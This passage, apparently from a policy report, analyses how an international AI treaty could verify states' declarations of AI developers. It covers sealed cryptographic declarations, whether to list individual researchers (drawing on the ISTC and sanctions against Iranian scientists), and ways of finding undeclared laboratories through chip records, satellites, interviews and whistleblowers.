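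### Five ways to handle a classified programme

Suppose State A has four classified AI programmes, which together use 60,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty could treat them in several ways.

| Approach | What other states receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | State A can move any project into the exempt category |
| Existence only | "The defence ministry trains large models" | One sentence could cover a small office or a huge laboratory |
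| Confidential annex | Names, places and capacity, under a promise of secrecy | The rival government reads it |
| Totals only | Four programmes, 60,000 H100-equivalents | Nobody can inspect a total |
| Managed access | A restricted visit to a particular site | State A must first admit that the site exists |

An exemption is the easiest option for governments to accept and the least useful. Declaring only that a programme exists is still useful, because the state cannot then deny it later. If State A declares that its navy trains no large models and an inspector then finds a naval centre training them, other states can challenge the declaration as false, which they could not do if naval work were exempt.

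Confidential annexes have worked well between nuclear rivals. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the US and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases and site diagrams. They agreed to keep these from the public but released many of the numbers. Its successor, New START, also combined public totals with confidential details and inspections. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that this ended the last binding arrangement for transparency between the US and Russian strategic forces.

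START's annexes gave each side information that was withheld from the public. That was tolerable because each side could already see the other's silos by satellite, and because a silo is hard to destroy even if the enemy knows where it is. A secret AI laboratory in an ordinary office building has much more to lose if a rival learns its address. Two governments may also keep each other's annexes safe because each holds the other's secrets, but an annex shared among a hundred treaty members could leak from any of them. A treaty that large could give the annexes only to a small unit in the treaty body, or let the US and China exchange theirs separately.

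Declaring only a total for classified work reveals less than itemizing it. The US already publishes the total budget of its intelligence agencies each year without saying how they divide it. For AI, the total could be compared with the chip register. Suppose chip makers have delivered 2 million H100-equivalents to State A, openly declared actors and small users account for 1.9 million, and State A declares a classified total of 60,000. That leaves 40,000 unaccounted for. The gap may come from chips in warehouses or from bad arithmetic, but State A would have to explain it. A dishonest government could choose a total that made the figures add up, so the method depends on an independent count of deliveries.

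Under managed access, inspectors enter a site and the host decides how much they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. This works at a chemical plant because the inspectors are there to look at pipes and tanks. In an AI laboratory, logging off the computers hides what they came to inspect. They could still count the racks or measure the electricity. A laboratory that declares 4,000 H100-equivalents should need about 5.6 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, and inspectors could check this at the power supply without seeing a screen. They would learn roughly how many chips the laboratory had, but not whether it was training a model.

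A measurement can sometimes answer one question without revealing much else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security recounts. American inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from a closed canister, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's one. No similarly simple instrument exists for telling a banned training run from a permitted one.

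The MIRI draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive facilities and lists the risk of leaking sensitive information as one of its own drawbacks. Lighter inspection seems a better concession than an exemption, but it should affect only how inspectors check a site. Sensitive sites should still appear on the list, because leaving them off would effectively exempt them.

State A could combine these methods. It would openly declare which ministries have classified programmes and publish a total, as a broad range, every 90 days. It could put the names and locations in a confidential annex if it trusted the people who would read it, or seal them if it didn't.

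### How a sealed declaration works

A state that makes a sealed declaration fixes the contents of its list now and reveals parts of it later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a system for North Korea. The US had asked for a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the talks would fail and leave the US with a list of targets. The same problem could arise with secret AI laboratories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the escrow among its cryptographic tools.

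The system relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Anyone with the text can repeat the calculation and get the same string. Nobody can practically recover the text from the string, or find two texts that produce the same string.

State A starts by writing an entry for each classified laboratory and hashing it together with two random numbers:

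h = Hash(r, s, entry)

State A chooses r and keeps it secret. Without r, a rival could work out the entry by guessing. If there were 10,000 plausible organisations, ten size bands and ten kinds of work, there would be only a million possible entries, and an ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a second and look for a match. If r is 256 bits long, each of those entries could be paired with about 10⁷⁷ values of r, which is far too many to try. The inspectors supply the other number, s. Including s proves that State A made the hash after receiving it, rather than taking the hash from an old file.

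State A then combines the hashes in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree. With four entries, the calculation is:

h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = Hash(h₃, h₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

State A publishes only the root, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. To reveal the third entry later, it gives the inspectors the entry and its random numbers, along with h₄ and h₁₂. They calculate h₃, then h₃₄, then the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry was in the original declaration and nobody has changed it. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three laboratories.

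An entry can also have layers. The outer layer might name the ministry and the type of work, and include a hash of the inner layer, which gives the number of chips and the largest training run. State A could open the outer layer in the first year and the inner one just before an inspection. The inner layer needs its own random number, or a rival could guess the figures and check them against the hash.

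Philippe and colleagues add a feature that helps with missing sites. They lay a grid over North Korea, with points about a mile apart, and give every point its own place in the tree:

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

Only 100 to 200 of these would contain a site. The others would hold a sealed statement that nothing is there, so an outsider couldn't tell the full places from the empty ones. If the US suspects a building, it gives the coordinates, and North Korea must open the matching place in the tree. With a plain list of hashes, a state could prove that a site was included but would have to open the whole list to prove that a site was not included.

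The grid would need some changes for AI actors. A company or a military unit has no natural coordinates, so State A would have to seal its entries by building and give each actor a permanent number to connect its sites. A computer could easily handle the few million points needed to cover the US at the same spacing. The bigger problem is that laboratories add chips and change buildings much faster than an army moves its warheads, so State A would have to publish a new root every 90 days and keep the old random numbers. If officials lost or destroyed those numbers, nobody could open the old declarations, including a new government like Syria's that inherited them.

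### What the seal proves

An opened entry proves that State A included it, in that form, when it made the commitment. This prevents a government from waiting to learn what its rivals have discovered and then adjusting its list to match. The entry could still be false, so inspectors still have to visit the laboratory.

Random selection would make lies riskier. Suppose State A seals 20 entries, two of them false, and inspectors choose five to open and check. The chance that they pick at least one of the false entries is about 45%:

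1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.45

This assumes that an inspection always exposes a false entry, but it may not expose one that describes last year's training. If State A chooses which entries to open to inspection, as North Korea might insist on doing, it will start with the true ones.

If State A leaves a laboratory off the list, however, inspectors cannot draw it, no matter how many entries they open. A seal cannot show that the list is complete. In the grid system, State A would have filed the laboratory's location as empty, and nobody would know unless they had a reason to ask about it. Philippe and colleagues accept this and rely on challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). If a challenged site is missing from the tree, inspectors go there to see whether anything forbidden is happening. They argue that the risk of exposure would encourage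 North Korea to submit a complete list from the beginning. That is plausible only if the other side has a decent chance of finding secret projects, and cryptography does not improve that chance.

Asking about a location also reveals what the challenger suspects and perhaps how it found out. The challenger could hide its real question among random ones, but the treaty would have to allow enough questions for this to work.

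The mathematics is the smallest concern. With a 256-bit hash, a state would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two declarations with the same root, which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. Hash functions do sometimes turn out to have weaknesses, and researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same hash under an old function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the seal holds if any one of them is sound. Each side could then contribute a function it trusts.

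Zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they let one party prove that hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing the data (*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, 2025). State A could use one to show that its sealed entries add up to the 60,000 H100-equivalents it had published. This would be better than publishing only a total, because State A could no longer invent a new breakdown for each inspection. However, the proof would still cover only the laboratories that State A had chosen to include.

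### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will settle such problems. He considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, and argues that improving one part of the checking can make another part worse. A state that fears spying limits the data it provides. The other state is then less sure that the first is complying, so it asks for more access or uses AI to draw more conclusions from the data it has, which makes the first state more afraid. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires still more access.

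Arms control has long involved a trade-off between checking and spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the information a state needs to check an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley adds the feedback loop and AI's part in driving it. He argues for it from the history of arms control, since no AI agreement exists in which to observe it.

An actor declaration is a milder case than the one he examines. It can be tested by adding facts about one of State A's classified laboratories, one at a time:

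| State A reveals | What others can check | What else they learn |
|---|---|---|
| That the laboratory exists | Whether this fits their own intelligence | Very little, if they already knew |
| Its address | Buildings and power lines, by satellite | Where to send spies, or missiles |
| Its capacity, every 90 days | Whether the chip register adds up | How quickly State A can expand |
| Detailed records of chip use | Whether a training run crossed a limit | The rhythm of experiments, breakdowns and military priorities |

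Each step gives more assurance and exposes more, as Daley expects, but the exposure rises unevenly. Los Alamos is publicly known, so naming it reveals almost nothing, while records of its chip use could reveal a great deal. His argument is strongest against continuous monitoring and fairly weak against a short list of names, except where the name itself is secret.

He is right that harmless-looking figures can combine into something sensitive. Suppose a cloud company declares 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the chip register shows 185,000 at its ordinary sites. Anyone who sees both figures can conclude that about 15,000 are somewhere else, perhaps in its classified data centres. State A could prevent this by reporting the company's capacity only as between 100,000 and 1 million. But then the treaty body couldn't notice if 15,000 chips were missing because of a treaty violation, which is the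 trade-off between secrecy and assurance that he describes.

The problem is worst where civilian and military work share a building. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley draws on their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same vessel might brew beer or grow a biological weapon. A laboratory on its own base is more like the silo, while a commercial cloud company with a classified customer is more like the brewery. An inspector who checks that customer will also see the company's trade secrets, so the contractors that are hardest to put on the right list are also the hardest to inspect safely.

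Some methods partly escape the trade-off. Inspectors could use the neutron measurements to identify the missile in the canister without seeing its design. A sealed declaration makes a state's later claims more credible before it reveals any of them. Daley allows for this, and wants monitoring systems in which the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability", and says it is conjecture whether anyone could achieve it for advanced computing against a determined government. Sealing partly achieves it for declarations, because the state decides what to unseal. But sealing postpones the exposure, and a state that never unseals anything gives very little assurance.

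The political half of his argument seems harder to answer. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the US wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. An actor declaration could fail in the same way, because no sealed list can rule out an unlisted laboratory, and opponents could treat that possibility as proof that the treaty was worthless. Negotiators could reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand how large an omission must be to matter. Omitting a laboratory with 1,200 H100-equivalents might call for a correction, while omitting one with 50,000 might count as a serious breach.

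Agreement also requires both sides to want warning of each other's progress. Daley concedes that a country with a lead it expects to keep has little reason to give its rival that warning. It would have even less reason to declare its classified laboratories, and a better-designed declaration form wouldn't change that.

He recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to positions. A sealed declaration would be unusually easy to test. The US and China could each seal a list of publicly known laboratories, such as Argonne and Peng Cheng, and practise opening entries on request. A failed test would embarrass a few officials but wouldn't reveal any secrets.

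## Deciding when to name individuals

Most of the entries discussed so far name an organisation. A treaty could also name people, for three quite different reasons.

| Reason | Example | What the entry would record |
|---|---|---|
| The person does large-scale work alone | Someone who rents 2,000 H100s in their own name | An activity |
| The person controls an organisation that does it | The owner behind a chain of holding companies | Who answers for an activity |
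| The person has scarce expertise | A researcher who knows how to make training far cheaper | What somebody knows, whether or not they use it |

An actor declaration should name anyone who trains large models, or who controls a company that does, for the same reason it names the company. The state can remove the name some time after the work stops. If a state listed people for their expertise, it would have to keep finding out where they worked, even after they had moved to a bank or retired, because they would still have that expertise. Monitoring people in this way needs a much stronger justification.

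The best justification for naming individuals is that a small team with a very efficient method might use too few chips to appear in any other record, but it would still need people who understand the method.

### MIRI's Article IX

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provides for monitoring experts because it bans some research as well as large training runs. Under Article IX, each state's domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers, tell them where the limits are, and penalise people who cross them. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting forbidden results discovered by accident, and share the reports with the treaty's technical body.

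The international measures are more intrusive, although the draft presents them only as options. The US and China could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now do closely related work, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. The two countries could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, and the technical body could monitor the researchers' employment status.

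The version of *Article IX* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies goes further by monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts" and having the treaty's own agency conduct the interviews. The November 2025 paper leaves out whereabouts, which is an improvement. Researchers could report their employer on an annual form, but tracking their movements would require border records or something more intrusive.

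The closest precedent for tracking whereabouts comes from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 1747 on Iran requires all states to notify a UN committee when a listed person enters or crosses their territory (reproduced in Greek Government Gazette, 2007). The Council had listed these people for supporting Iran's sensitive nuclear work. An AI researcher whose work is legal but close to what is banned has done nothing comparable.

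Under Article IX, the technical body should keep sensitive information confidential where possible when it reports to the treaty's Executive Council. But Article X requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and China for their own verification efforts. Those efforts build on the two countries' intelligence services, so the researchers' details would reach the governments with the most to gain from recruiting them. The draft acknowledges that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but says the current course is riskier.

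### How many experts there are

The draft argues that it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of top AI researchers because there are so few of them. It puts the technical staff of the leading companies at around 5,000, starting from the published contributor lists for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2:

470 + 1,135 + 559 + 199 + 177 + 168 = 2,708

The draft rounds the total up to 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their staff to be counted, and other companies may also have capable staff. Nearly half of the estimate is therefore an allowance for uncounted people. The count itself is also rough, because companies differ in whom they credit and someone who changed employers may be on two lists.

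The draft adds that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Its evidence is an interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. This is one manager's hiring standard, and a government might worry about many people who would not meet it. The draft also says, without citing a source, that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

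An expert list could therefore have 150 names or 70,000, depending on who set the cutoff. If it had 5,000 names and one researcher in five changed jobs each year, officials would have to record about 20 moves a week. A short list would be easier to maintain but would miss newcomers. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, and one of its eight authors was an intern whom a government would have been very unlikely to list as a critical expert beforehand.

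The draft suggests that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals in the chip industry, which employs around a million people, because a few rogue engineers could hardly make their own chips. The same argument applies to AI developers as long as a frontier model needs thousands of chips.

### The Soviet weapons scientists

MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, as its precedent for monitoring employment. The US, the EU, Japan and Russia founded it in 1992 to keep the scientists from leaving for countries that wanted weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* explains. It opened in Moscow in 1994.

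Scientists proposed projects through their institutes, and their own government had to approve each proposal before foreign governments chose which to fund. The money went directly into the scientists' bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day when the average daily wage in Russia was about $4, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of American support for the ISTC and a sister centre in Ukraine.

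ISTC's *Fact Sheets* says that over 76,000 scientists had received grants by December 2017, worth $569.4 million in total, or about $7,500 each. There were more recipients than the highest estimate of the number of senior Soviet weapons scientists (75,000), but they included junior staff and some people who had never worked on weapons.

It was much weaker as a way of keeping track of experts. GAO found that about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, which was between 9% and 22% of an estimated total of 30,000 to 75,000. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and auditors had no right to ask what they did the rest of the time. American officials also relied on the scientists' governments to certify who was a weapons expert. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so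 the projects didn't reach the scientists who were perhaps of greatest concern.

The evidence on results is mixed but fairly encouraging. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre was good for international security. However, the National Academies, to which the council belongs, noted that most of the scientists still had jobs at weapons institutes and might be doing weapons research part of the time. In a later survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Western grants made scientists significantly less likely to consider it. In testimony called *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO cautioned that it is inherently difficult to assess how aid affects scientists' motives.

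In 2010, Russia's president signed a decree to leave the ISTC, and in 2015 the centre closed its Moscow office and moved to Kazakhstan, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Whatever other governments had learned about Russian scientists through the centre began to go out of date.

The ISTC seems a better precedent for paying experts than for tracking them. Scientists gave their names because they wanted the grants, and countries in a treaty that put AI researchers out of work could make a similar offer, though it would cost more. Five times the average American wage is roughly $350,000 a year, so paying 5,000 researchers that much would cost about $1.75 billion annually, and the most sought-after researchers already earn far more.

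### Objections to a list of experts

Privacy law would be an obstacle to naming individuals, especially in Europe. EU data protection law lets public bodies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and restricts transfers outside the EU, including to international organisations. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of company owners, but left the authorities' access in place. A treaty that named owners confidentially could probably survive a similar challenge. A list of experts would be harder to defend because many of the people on it would not be doing anything the treaty restricts.

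Universities would object too. The MIRI draft treats teaching and publishing as possible ways of assisting banned research, so a professor who works near the boundary might switch to another subject once she knows that officials have a file on her. Her students might never enter the field. American courts have not settled how far the government can control knowledge that private citizens produce. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Researchers would probably challenge even a duty to register.

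A government could also use the list to pressure its own researchers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the US. Governments don't need a treaty to do this, but a treaty would give them a publicly acceptable reason to keep their records on researchers up to date. Even participants in a peaceful programme may fear being identified. The people in Moscow who helped with the Stimson Center's *Toxic Archipelago*, a study of the ISTC's work with chemical and biological weapons experts, asked the author not to name them.

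Rival governments could use the list for recruitment. In 1945 American officers searched for German rocket engineers using a list that Germany had compiled for its own war research, and the US later employed many of them under Operation Paperclip. In 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise. The US State Department later mentioned anecdotal reports that officials from countries seeking weapons had approached former Soviet scientists. Staff lists can also be targets for theft. Iran's intelligence minister claimed to have obtained a full list of staff in Israel's nuclear weapons programme, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*.

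### The Iranian nuclear scientists

The most serious danger is violence. In March 2007 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, an Iranian nuclear scientist. His entry in the Council's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions against Iran concerning nuclear weapons* (2025) gives his birthplace, two possible birth years and his post at the defence ministry. It also records that he worked closely with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's nuclear weapons programme and was also on the list.

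Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived an assassination attempt in 2010, but Israel killed him in June 2025, during its 12-day war with Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six Iranian nuclear scientists killed before that war and almost 20 killed during it. The attacks also killed many of their relatives.

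None of this shows that the UN list caused the deaths. Abbasi-Davani ran Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013, sat in parliament and stood for president, so he would have been publicly known without the list. Israel also had much better sources, including the weapons programme archive it took from Tehran in 2018.

Iran has alleged a connection in another case. After a bomb killed the scientist Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012, Iran's deputy UN ambassador said there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists, RFE/RL reported. He also said that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*.

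An AI list calls for caution whether or not Iran was right. Somebody decided these people were critical to a dangerous programme and killed them for it, and an expert list would attach the same label to AI researchers who are now obscure. Article XII of MIRI's draft would let states act pre-emptively to stop anyone from developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. A government considering force would find a list of critical researchers very useful.

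A published name is also hard to withdraw. When the UN restored its Iran sanctions in September 2025, the list had 43 individuals on it, according to a notice from Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency. The first was still Abbasi-Davani, who had died three months earlier.

### Alternatives to naming experts

A state could list posts instead of names, such as "head of model training, Laboratory 4". The entry would stay accurate when somebody left, and the treaty body would still know whom to ask for. This would not hide anyone's identity at a famous company, since anyone can look up who runs its research. It might not have hidden much in Iran either, where the UN Security Council (2012) list identifies a man as head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. People most need protection in secret laboratories, and listing posts protects them best there because outsiders don't know who the staff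 are.

Alternatively, the national authority could keep the names and share one with the treaty body only for a specific reason, much as the IAEA can ask who is working in a suspicious building. This would hide most names from rival governments, but not from the researchers' own government or from hackers. In 2015 the US disclosed that hackers had stolen 21.5 million people's records from its personnel office, most of them from background checks. The authority should therefore collect names only for people who are responsible for a listed actor, and delete them when the actor leaves the list.

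The narrowest option is to name only people who exceed the compute threshold themselves. Under the test suggested earlier, that means using more than 1,000 H100-equivalents on average over a year. At $2 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $17.5 million:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $17.5 million

Very few people spend $17.5 million on training their own models. The individual in the imaginary State A, whose largest run took 10²⁴ FLOP, would have needed an average of only about 80 chips over the year for that run. Anyone who spent $17.5 million would probably set up a company to limit their liability, so most countries might have no individuals to declare. The category should still exist, because otherwise a rich person could stay off the list by not setting up a company.

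It is probably best to name people who exceed the threshold, to name in a confidential field any private owners who control a listed company, and to identify everyone else by the post they hold. An individual's entry needs a nationality and a country of residence, but the national authority can keep the date of birth and home address, and can forward any questions.

This would leave out a small team of experts with few chips. A list of experts would help find such a team only if the team's members were already on the list and their government wanted to find them. A government that had hired the team could report that its members still taught at a university. States that worry about such teams would do better to offer experts civilian work, as the ISTC did, and a safe way to report what they have seen.

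## Checking the list for missing actors

A country's list of AI actors contains only those its government found and chose to declare, so other states need evidence from outside the list to judge whether anyone is missing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful framework for finding missing actors. This working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews, and divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for everything that known data centres do and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

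Searching for a missing actor is part of the second job. If an unlisted start-up rents chips from a large cloud company, inspectors already know which building the chips are in and have to identify the customer using them. They may have to find the building first if the missing actor is a military laboratory with its own chips on its own base.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. The last column of the table describes what each could reveal about an organisation that is not on the list.

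| Layer | How it works | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unexplained work in a known data centre |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Unexplained work in a known data centre |
| Analogue sensors | Instruments measure power use, for example, to estimate total computing | The amount of unexplained work |
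| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | The organisation's name, location and work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Unlisted clients, partners or employers |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Potentially anything |

The first three layers use equipment in or beside the chips, so they work only on chips that somebody has already found. If these layers detect more computing than the declared tenants account for, the operator would have to explain the difference, which might reveal an unlisted developer.

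The other three layers could find a building that nobody knew about, and they need no new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. They also say each of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, which seems optimistic for hidden organisations. The three layers that rely on people can fail together, because a small, loyal staff who refuse to talk to inspectors will probably refuse to talk to foreign spies too.

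The framework covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. An actor averaging just over 1,000 H100-equivalents over a year, the threshold suggested earlier, would be at the bottom of that range.

### Following the chips

Chip records are the best place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because a developer could spread one training run across many smaller sites.

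*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how far this and other methods could go. It reports that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% to particular facilities, although that project covered only the largest data centres. Owners seem easier to identify than locations, which helps when checking a list of actors.

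Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand actors at the suggested threshold, or for a single very large actor.

Sales records are easy to check if the manufacturers cooperate, but inspectors would also need cloud companies' customer records to find developers that rent chips. Sales records also don't show where chips go once they leave the official trade. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had been smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide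 because the researchers had to extrapolate from scattered evidence.

Chinese officials may know which companies hold smuggled chips but hesitate to declare those companies, since doing so would expose them and perhaps their suppliers to American penalties. An amnesty for past breaches of export controls would remove one reason to leave such companies off the list.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the US, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group puts an 80% probability on that range and assumes that both governments are competent. The range is equivalent to roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips above. A comment on the group's post *additional research for plan a* quotes the estimate.

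*Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. This is much higher than Epoch AI's 78%, but Epoch AI has to work from public information, while governments could order companies to hand over their records.

These estimates come from a model of a future agreement, and nobody has tested them. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, since American officials might strongly suspect a project long before they could prove it.

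The range describes how much computing a state could divert, not the probability that somebody would discover the project that used it. That probability is harder to estimate because the past record includes only the secrets that came out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the monitoring network for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But the public would not know about any nuclear weapons work that a state had kept sufficiently secret.

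### Looking for buildings

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from above | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
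| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioners, perhaps on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which they assume is the power 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that. This was only one test, on known facilities. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but that a state deliberately hiding its chips might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

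Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from earlier estimates of the number of data centres that about 1,300 to 30,000 worldwide are large enough for 1,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the low figure, inspectors would have many buildings to rule out.

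The methods also differ in how much they depend on the suspected state. Any government that has satellites or can buy satellite images can use this method without the state's permission. Aircraft can take closer pictures, but the state can refuse to let them in. Electricity records have to come from the power companies, and a government that is hiding a laboratory could stop the companies from sharing them or alter the figures.

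These methods may show that a building probably contains thousands of chips, but none of them identifies the occupant. To find out who is working there, the treaty body would need the right, suggested earlier, to ask the host state.

### Following the people

A hidden developer needs staff as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and several would also help find actors missing from the list.

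Procurement and hiring records are among the cheapest sources. Tender notices, cloud contracts and job advertisements often name the organisation that is buying or recruiting. If ten well-known researchers leave listed companies in the same month and none of them appears at another listed company, it is probably worth finding out where they went. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, which could work even if the organisation doesn't advertise. But searching bank records is intrusive, and a military laboratory can avoid hiring by transferring staff from elsewhere in the government. AI systems may also do much of the research in future, so developers would need to hire fewer people.

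Publications can reveal an organisation through its researchers' affiliations. The IAEA already studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. Some people who opposed a ban might publish forbidden results on principle. A secret laboratory would not publish, but a lack of papers could also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A lack of papers would be a weaker clue today because many AI companies already keep their best methods secret.

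Interviews can connect a listed organisation to an unlisted one. An engineer might mention a client that is missing from the declaration, and inspectors could then ask the client's government about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. But interviewees are unlikely to name a secret laboratory run by their own government if that government supervises the interview, as suggested earlier. Polygraphs would not solve this problem, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

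Whistleblowers can provide the most complete answer, including the organisation's name, its location and the people in charge. Their chances of exposing a project depend heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person with knowledge of a secret laboratory has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

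500 people: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

50 people: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

The 0.2% figure is invented, and people in a secret laboratory influence one another, so the real chances could be much higher or lower. A government can also reduce those chances by telling most of the staff very little.

Rewards might make reporting more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Large rewards would also attract false reports, which someone would have to investigate. A person who exposes a government's secret laboratory needs protection more than money. Article X of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have states offer asylum to whistleblowers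 and their families and cancel contract terms that forbid reporting. The article also covers suppliers, who may know about a laboratory's cooling system without meeting its researchers.

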